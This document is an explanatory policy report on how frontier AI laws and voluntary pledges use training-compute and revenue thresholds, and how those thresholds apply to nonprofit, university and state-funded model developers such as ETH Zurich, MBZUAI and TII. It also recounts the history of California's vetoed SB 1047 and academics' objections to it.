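# How revenue and compute thresholds in frontier AI laws treat nonprofit and academic developers

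## How laws decide which AI developers they cover

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require certain developers to take steps such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Each law's duties apply only above a set threshold, and these thresholds are based mainly on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's yearly revenue.

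Most frontier AI developers are companies that sell access to their models. Noncommercial developers, such as nonprofits, universities and state-funded institutes, also train models, usually smaller ones, but selling them is not their main purpose. A revenue test may exclude these developers however capable their models become, while a compute test may cover them even if they have no revenue to pay for compliance.

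### Training compute

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations, the figure in the three state laws, would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year.

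For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The 6 in the formula is roughly the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain whom the EU's AI Act covers, give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1,300 times larger. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For sparse models, which use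 only some of their parameters at a time, the calculation uses the number of active parameters instead of the total.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, with a 30% margin of error. Many noncommercial developers publish their parameter and token counts, so outsiders can estimate their compute, but the leading companies mostly keep these figures private.

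There is less agreement on which operations to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run and ignore later fine-tuning, which usually added about 1% to the compute used. Developers have since begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run. For its threshold on the riskiest models, the Commission counts nearly all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for producing private synthetic training data. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments, which contribute only what researchers learn from them.

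### What the thresholds measure

The fullest official discussion of thresholds is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should approach AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The resulting report has a chapter on scoping, the question of which organisations a rule should cover. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

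Legislators set thresholds for two reasons. Thresholds spare small organisations costs they could not afford, and they let a regulator concentrate on the few organisations that matter most. American law has many examples. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is generally exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion in assets gets extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Bommasani and colleagues concede that every threshold is crude. Risk rises gradually, but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and lawmakers tend to base it on whatever they can measure.

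AI laws most often use compute to decide which developers they cover, as a proxy for what a model can do. Heim and Koessler base the case for compute on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, which tends to go with greater ability. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so Heim and Koessler expected a high threshold to keep duties away from small actors without a separate test of wealth. This reasoning bears directly on noncommercial developers.

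That last advantage may not last. Each year, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and chips perform more operations per dollar. Heim and Koessler saw that these trends support opposite changes to the threshold. There is a case for lowering it if 10^25 operations produce a more capable model than before, and for raising it if poorer organisations can now afford that much compute. A legislator who worries about both has a reason to add a second test based on the developer's financial resources.

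Compute is also "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), because it only approximates a model's ability, and ability only approximates risk. Bommasani and colleagues add that compute leaves out how widely people use a model. Their advice is much the same as Heim and Koessler's, which is to use compute as an easy first filter and let closer examination determine the rest.

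A training-cost threshold works like a compute threshold but is set in dollars. SB 1047 included one of $100 million. Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost hard to compare across developers. The comparison is even harder for a university that trains on a public supercomputer and may never receive a bill, so a law has to specify how to price that computing time. Some proposals use research spending, which is broader than the cost of any one model because it includes everything an organisation spends on AI development in a year, whether or not it sells anything.

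Revenue is a different kind of threshold because it describes the developer rather than the model. It serves as a proxy for the developer's ability to pay for the engineers, lawyers and auditors that compliance requires. The three state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates (organisations under common control with it), had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It is not obvious how much of a noncommercial developer's income counts, because the money may come from grants, gifts or state funding.

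Bommasani and colleagues advised against "generic developer-level thresholds" such as headcount. They argued that a test of size would miss small organisations, which can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and would catch huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. The second objection is much weaker when a law combines revenue with compute, as the three states do, since a carmaker that trains nothing large isn't covered. The first objection still applies, because a developer with a very capable model and little revenue falls below the threshold, and noncommercial developers are the most likely to fit that description. However, Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that a test of revenue or headcount may be appropriate where the aim is to shelter start-ups.

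Two other kinds of threshold don't depend on money. One is based on a model's measured abilities, such as how well it finds weaknesses in software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. That definition changes as the field advances, whereas the 10^26 compute threshold stays fixed until a legislature or agency changes it. The other kind is based on impact, such as the number of users. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. Both kinds come closer to measuring what legislators care about, but a finished model can't be tested before it exists, and it has no user numbers before its release. Neither kind can therefore trigger duties that a developer has to meet earlier.

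The EU has already raised one compute threshold because its draft figure relied partly on models from noncommercial developers. The AI Act places its basic duties on general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's final guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a guide figure for identifying them. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. In a footnote, the Commission explains that several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which had trained them only for research. It removed these models from its sample because it considered them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". The footnote does not exempt a university whose own model exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

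### Noncommercial developers and open weights

EleutherAI is a nonprofit developer that began as a group of volunteers. It released Pythia, a family of language models that Bommasani and colleagues cite as fully open.

The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads a consortium that builds models for Indian languages under the name BharatGen. According to IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative*, the consortium includes eight other institutions and has set up a not-for-profit company to do the work. India's Department of Science and Technology supports BharatGen with 2.35 billion rupees. BharatGen's legal form could affect whether a law covers it, because an exemption for universities would not necessarily cover a company that universities founded.

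The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is state-funded and best known for its Falcon series of language models. Robotics and Automation News describes it as the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. TII also has commercial ties. Amazon (2025) announced a collaboration with TII and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that sells AI products to businesses, and already offered several Falcon models through its cloud service. On balance, TII still fits the definition because research is its main purpose, but a regulator could disagree.

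All three organisations have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. This greatly benefits academic science, since researchers can inspect and alter these models in ways that a company's hosted service does not allow. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses that control because the copies are on machines it cannot reach. Deleting the original or publishing a corrected version does not change those copies, and anyone with modest skill and hardware can retrain one to remove its safeguards.

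For open-weight models, the duties that apply before release matter most. A threshold based on the number of users suits these models poorly, because the weights have already spread by the time the number is high, and Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models may not know how people use them. Incident reports remain useful to everyone else, but the developer cannot respond to them by recalling the model.

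### Who has signed the voluntary pledges

Before any of these laws took effect, governments relied on promises from developers. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The clauses on protecting model weights refer to unreleased weights, so they stop applying to an open-weight developer's model once its weights are published.

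Fifteen of the sixteen original signatories are companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other, TII, is noncommercial, although the UK government called all sixteen "AI tech companies" in its announcement. Four more companies signed in February 2025, and MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. TII is therefore the only noncommercial signatory among the twenty.

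TII seems not to have kept the signatories' central promise, which was to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at that time placed TII among six signatories without a framework. The other five were companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, so TII's failure to publish had little to do with being noncommercial.

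Later pledges have added almost no nonprofit or academic developers. In December 2024 an industry alliance in China launched safety commitments that include a promise of appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists seventeen first signatories. All are companies, including two that belong to state-owned telecom groups, which sell services commercially.

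Developers sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with a binding law. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. None is recognisably a university or a state institute, though a few of the names are obscure.

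One other noncommercial developer, BharatGen, has signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The commitments are mild. Participants agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, complained that people constantly discussed risks such as loss of control over AI in the corridors, but the official outcome left them out.

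Governments and industry bodies aimed these pledges at companies, and the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which few noncommercial developers would claim to have. An organisation missing from the pledges may not have been invited and may have had no reason to ask, so its absence doesn't show that it refused. Whatever the reason, EleutherAI and the universities have made no promise about severe risks in any of these documents, and the one state institute that did had no public framework by the end of 2025.

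The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, sees voluntary commitments as a way to create a floor of agreed practice and "not a replacement for regulation". These commitments apply only to developers who have signed them. Nearly all noncommercial developers have signed none, so any duty they have concerning severe risks must come from legislation, and the thresholds determine whether that legislation covers them.

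## How close noncommercial models have come to the compute thresholds

The largest well-documented training run by a noncommercial developer used about three quarters of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That is less than a tenth of 10^26, the figure in the three state laws. The main noncommercial language models used many times more than 10^23 operations, the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose AI models.

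### Compute behind the released models

Apertus is the noncommercial model closest to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and its larger version has 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training this version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less.

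In July 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5, made by training the first version further. The 70B model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by Public AI, which offers Apertus to users outside Switzerland. By the formula, that adds about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 7.6 × 10^24. The total is somewhat higher when estimated from hardware use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report, gives 1.5 million chip-hours for the extra training. The original run took about 6 million. If the chips worked at the same pace both times, the extra training took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 8.4 × 10^24. They may have worked more slowly the second time, in which case the lower total is more accurate.

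Apertus 1.5 is close enough to 10^25 operations that the counting method matters. Adding the Commission's 30% margin of error brings the lower total to 9.9 × 10^24. Neither total includes the later fine-tuning, which also counts toward the threshold. The project also had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, enough for about 10^25 operations at the pace of the original run. However, such an allocation also has to cover evaluation and failed experiments, which mostly don't count.

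The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, has trained a much larger model than Apertus with much less compute. In September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2-Horizon, a family of six models that it called the largest fully open models in history. "Fully open" means that a developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. The biggest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, five times as many as Apertus, but it is sparse and uses only about 23.6 billion of them on each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 17 trillion training tokens, so the model's compute comes to 6 × 23.6 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12, or about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on a further 330 billion tokens added about 2%, and some reinforcement learning added more.

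The family's 32B model took about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as the 375B model, because it is dense and was trained on almost 24 trillion tokens. All six models together used about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This total has no legal effect because the thresholds apply to each model separately, but MBZUAI could have come very close to 10^25 by using the same compute on a single model.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, works on a smaller scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, the larger with 32 billion parameters. Training at that size on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as many as any K2-Horizon model was trained on.

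Three older models are now mainly of historical interest:

- BLOOM came from BigScience, an international research collaboration that trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It had 176 billion parameters but only about 366 billion training tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Falcon 180B, from TII, had 3.5 trillion training tokens and used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes this as the largest openly documented pretraining run at the time.
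- The first large K2 model had 65 billion parameters. It used about 35% less compute than Meta's Llama 2 70B, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so K2's total was about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | 2026 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76 times | 76% | 7.6% |
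| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46 times | 46% | 4.6% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 2026 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24 times | 24% | 2.4% |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67 times | 67% | 6.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 2025 | about 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1.1% |
| K2 65B | LLM360 | 2025 report (historical) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 times | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 2023 (historical) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38 times | 38% | 3.8% |
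| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 (historical) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9 times | 3.9% | 0.4% |

Only small models still fall below 10^23 FLOP. Training the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training the largest model in EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 12 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

It is harder to tell whether Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute, has crossed the 10^25 threshold. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a model with one trillion parameters, more than twice as many as any model in the table. Its training compute depends partly on how many of those parameters are active for each token. If all of them were, Intern-S1-Pro would pass 10^25 after only 1.7 trillion training tokens. If it used the same share as the 375B K2-Horizon model, about 6%, it would need about 27 trillion.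 *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the model's predecessor was trained on data that included over 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific material, so 1.7 trillion is a realistic count for this laboratory. Models with a trillion parameters are usually sparse, which makes a total below 10^25 more likely. Even so, Intern-S1-Pro is the model here most likely to exceed the threshold.

Schlag (2026), a leader of the Apertus project, lists OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and AI Singapore among the other noncommercial developers that publish everything. If MBZUAI is right that K2-Horizon is the largest fully open release, none of them had released a bigger model by September 2026. They could still have used more compute than K2-Horizon, as Apertus did with far fewer parameters.

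### The cost of reaching each threshold

A recent AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The cost falls in proportion, to about $14 million for 10^25 operations and $140,000 for 10^23. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) puts the cost of 10^23 somewhat higher, at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

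The Apertus run was less efficient than this. It used 6 million chip-hours to perform 6.74 × 10^24 operations, an average of 31% of 10^15 operations per second for each chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 89 million chip-hours and cost nearly $180 million.

Even that figure is too low, because the 6 million chip-hours don't include time lost to failures and slow early stages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with a working setup could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours, including overheads. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 131 million chip-hours and cost about $260 million.

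Research code can be slower still. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a project on images of human brain tissue whose pretraining took about 316,000 chip-hours on JUPITER, a German public supercomputer. The chips performed 9.4 × 10^22 operations, about 8% of what they would have done at 10^15 operations per second each. That is just below 10^23, but the total covers several models, none of them general-purpose.

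These sums cover only the main training run. A developer also has to pay staff, prepare data and run many smaller experiments to choose a design.

A noncommercial developer may not have to pay the rental price. CSCS granted Apertus time on its own machine. TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 chips, so a developer with enough money doesn't need its own supercomputer. A well-funded institute could afford a bill of $14 million. The Indian government's support for BharatGen, worth more than $20 million, would cover a run of 10^25 at the assumed price but only a small part of a run of 10^26.

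### Time on public supercomputers

Several governments already own enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. The figures in the table below are again calculated by assuming that each chip runs at 40% of 10^15 operations per second and that every chip works on one model.

| Machine | AI chips | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps (CSCS, Switzerland) | 10,752 | 27 | 269 |
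| JUPITER (Jülich, Germany) | about 24,000 | 12 | 121 |
| El Capitan (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US) | about 44,500 | 6.5 | 65 |

In practice, no single project gets a whole machine for that long. The part of Alps set aside for machine learning had about 6,000 chips when the Swiss team trained Apertus, and the 70B model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them over several months. With 4,096 chips at the assumed speed, 10^25 operations would take 71 days and 10^26 almost two years. At the pace Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider realistic once overheads are included, they would take about 134 days and more than three and a half years.

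Adding chips to a training run speeds it up less than proportionally, because each chip spends more of its time exchanging data. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the same model on between 32 and 4,096 chips, each chip did about 80% as much useful work in the largest setup as in the smallest. A run on all of Alps would probably be even less efficient per chip.

These supercomputers also serve other users. Apertus was already the largest computing job Alps had run, and El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. A 10^26 run would therefore require a government to give one model most of a national supercomputer for months, while a 10^25 run would need only modestly more compute than CSCS has already granted.

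Noncommercial developers have reached both the parameter count and the token count needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run, but in different models. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and the 32B K2-Horizon model was trained on almost 24 trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens would take almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

The next version of Apertus may be the first noncommercial model to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. CSCS (2026) says the team plans regular updates over the coming years. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years", and the official roadmap puts it in 2027, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Hernández-Cano and colleagues listed larger models as one direction for future work. If Apertus 2 is a larger dense model trained on at least as much data, it will probably exceed the threshold. With a sparse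 design, the team could build a larger model and stay well below it, as MBZUAI did.

### Current counts and projections

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks training compute, has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Companies, including the Saudi state-owned oil company Aramco, developed all 33. Epoch gives only two an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It also lists 22 other models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't rule out that they reached that level.

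Far more models have exceeded 10^23, probably at least 324 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch considered 156 of them notable, for example because they set a benchmark record or attracted many citations.

In the same work, Epoch projected how many notable models would pass 10^26. It first extrapolated the compute of each year's largest run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with a few close to it and many far below. The middle scenario gives about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment stalls, the figures are about 10 and 61. If investment booms and more developers share in it, they are about 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the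 AI policy research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

These totals don't show how many of the models will come from noncommercial developers, but the record so far suggests that very few of those above 10^26 FLOP will. Between Falcon 180B in September 2023 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, the compute used in the largest documented noncommercial run only doubled. Compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Falcon 180B used about 18% of the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Apertus 1.5 used about 1.5% of the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch lists as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

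If noncommercial compute keeps growing at the pace of the last three years, it will pass 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 around 2037. If it starts growing as fast as compute at the leading companies, it will pass 10^26 in early 2028. These projections are weak evidence because they extrapolate from so few training runs, and one large government grant could make them wrong. The prediction for 10^25 is much safer, since passing it would take only about a third more compute than Apertus used.

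### Uncertainty in the figures

Most estimates for noncommercial models are fairly good because these developers publish so much, but the formula counts only the training that went into the final model. During pretraining of the 375B K2-Horizon model, the prediction error sometimes jumped sharply. The team resumed training from an earlier saved copy 40 times, once going back more than 4,000 of the run's 450,000 steps. A count based on chip-hours would include the discarded steps.

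Generating synthetic data can also add to a model's compute total. The K2-Horizon team used other models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a generator with 30 billion active parameters would have used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train the 375B model. None of this counts towards the EU threshold, because MBZUAI has published its pretraining data, but a developer that kept the same data private would have to include it.

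Estimates are much less reliable for developers that disclose little. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Where a developer publishes no training details, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Apertus 1.5 and below the EU threshold, but the benchmark method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

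Epoch's list could also miss a noncommercial model. Its researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies with large stocks of chips, but they looked for lesser-known developers mainly through benchmark results and download figures. A large model that a state institute trained for government use and never released would not appear in either. The absence of universities and institutes from the list is therefore good evidence only about published models.

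Models trained with little compute can still be capable. On one test of using software tools, the 375B K2-Horizon model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, though it used only 2.4% of the state laws' compute threshold. A comparison within the K2-Horizon family shows the effect of design more clearly. MBZUAI trained a sparse 36B model on the same data as the dense 32B model, and the sparse model came within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark with about one seventh of the compute. A noncommercial developer can therefore keep improving its models for some time without approaching a threshold.

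Training runs shared by several partners create another gap. Suppose two institutes train the same model in turn, each using 6 × 10^24 operations on its own supercomputer. The training would total 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but neither institute would have a record of a run above 10^25. Consortia such as BharatGen could easily divide work this way. An outsider could calculate the total only if every partner published its share, and a regulator would still have to decide which partner had trained the model.

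## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the objections of academics

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Unlike the state laws that followed, the bill had no revenue threshold. Many academics opposed it because they expected it to damage university research, although no university had trained a model anywhere near the size it covered.

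### The test for a covered model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties on the developer of a "covered model". The final text defined this as a model that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning someone else's covered model could also count, above separate limits. The developer had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, regardless of what it had actually paid. A university with free time on a public supercomputer would therefore have had to price that time as if it had rented the chips.

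An earlier draft could have covered much smaller training runs. Under the 16 May version, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), a model would have been covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Better algorithms would have lowered the compute needed to meet that standard each year. MBZUAI's largest K2-Horizon model, trained in 2026 with about 2% of 10^26 operations, might well have met it. Wiener then announced that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million, according to Transformer, an AI policy publication. The final bill kept the cost test and dropped the performance comparison. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure each year, but not the $100 million, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

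The test did not depend on the developer's revenue or purpose. A developer was any "person" that carried out the initial training, and "person" included corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". A nonprofit or private university that spent enough would have had the same duties as a company. The definition of "person" also included any "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could probably have treated a consortium that trained one model as a single developer.

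It is less clear whether the bill covered public universities. The word "nongovernmental" suggests that it left out state bodies, in which case it would have covered Stanford but not Berkeley. But the University of California is legally a corporation, and the list included corporations.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

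The bill treated public release like commercial release, so developers that gave their models away would still have had these duties. Developers that kept a model in-house would also have had to assess it before using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, a university laboratory would have had to assess its own covered model before using it to study proteins, even if nobody outside had access.

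The penalties were also based on compute. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the market price of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A university that trained a model on granted supercomputer time would still have faced a penalty based on the market price of that time, even though it had not paid for it.

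### What academics said

Much of the academic argument took place within a few days in August 2024. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticised the bill in Fortune on 6 August, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). Li made three main objections:

- The bill would hold developers liable when other people misused their models, which no developer can fully predict.
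- It would require a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. Programmers would hesitate to build on open models that somebody might later delete.
- It would cripple academic research, because students and researchers depend on open-weight models and already have far less data and compute than the large companies.

Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold at the time. The worry was that if governments invested much more in public-sector AI, as Li wanted, universities could train models large enough for the bill to cover.

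In the same week, researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which was also campaigning against the bill, reported the statement's contents. The signatories included University of California faculty, but only postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from the other two universities. They expected the bill to harm research by discouraging open-source releases. They also called the forecasting of AI risks unscientific and considered the bill's exceptions for open-weight models insufficient.

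One noncommercial developer, EleutherAI, objected directly in a letter to Wiener on 8 August, written with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But they thought developers of general-purpose tools could not give "reasonable assurance" about what users would do with them. They also predicted that startups, researchers and academic institutions would soon pass the compute threshold.

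After the bill passed, an *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that it would stifle open-source AI development and discourage investment.

Academics were also among the bill's most prominent supporters. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) with Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and let developers assess their own risks. They replied to the complaint about innovation that only the largest startups could afford a $100 million training run. They did not discuss universities, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to them.

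### Replies and amendments

Li's objection to the kill switch was mostly a misreading. The shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, so a student who had downloaded a model's weights would have kept them. Bengio (2024) answered Li in Fortune on 15 August, in an article that Wiener's office had helped to arrange, and said the exception was there to make compliance possible for open-source developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and writer on AI, made the same point in an open reply to Li. TIME reported that Wiener had already described the exception in an interview in July, so it was not a late concession.

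TIME also noted that Li's startup had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. The funding is a reason to check Li's claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

Liability was a more serious concern, and Wiener amended the bill on 15 August partly to narrow it. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance", the phrase EleutherAI and its co-signatories had criticised, with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A developer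 would be responsible for what someone else did with its model only if the model had materially enabled the harm.

Other amendments dealt with research more directly. Wiener moved CalCompute to the University of California to help academics who lacked large-scale computing, but the bill did not fund it, and even planning it depended on money from a later state budget. The new Board of Frontier Models, which would approve changes to the compute threshold, was to have nine members, including two academics with expertise in AI and one member of the open-source community.

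Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that these changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state had a large budget deficit, so not all of them were responses to academics. One dropped a planned regulatory division. The amendments added no exemption for universities or nonprofits, and open-weight developers still had to consider what others might do with modified copies of their models.

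### Who could have met the cost test

In 2024, no noncommercial developer came close to being covered by SB 1047. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June that the bill would cover no existing system. That was still true at the end of the year, when Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations and only about 20 trained with more than 10^25.

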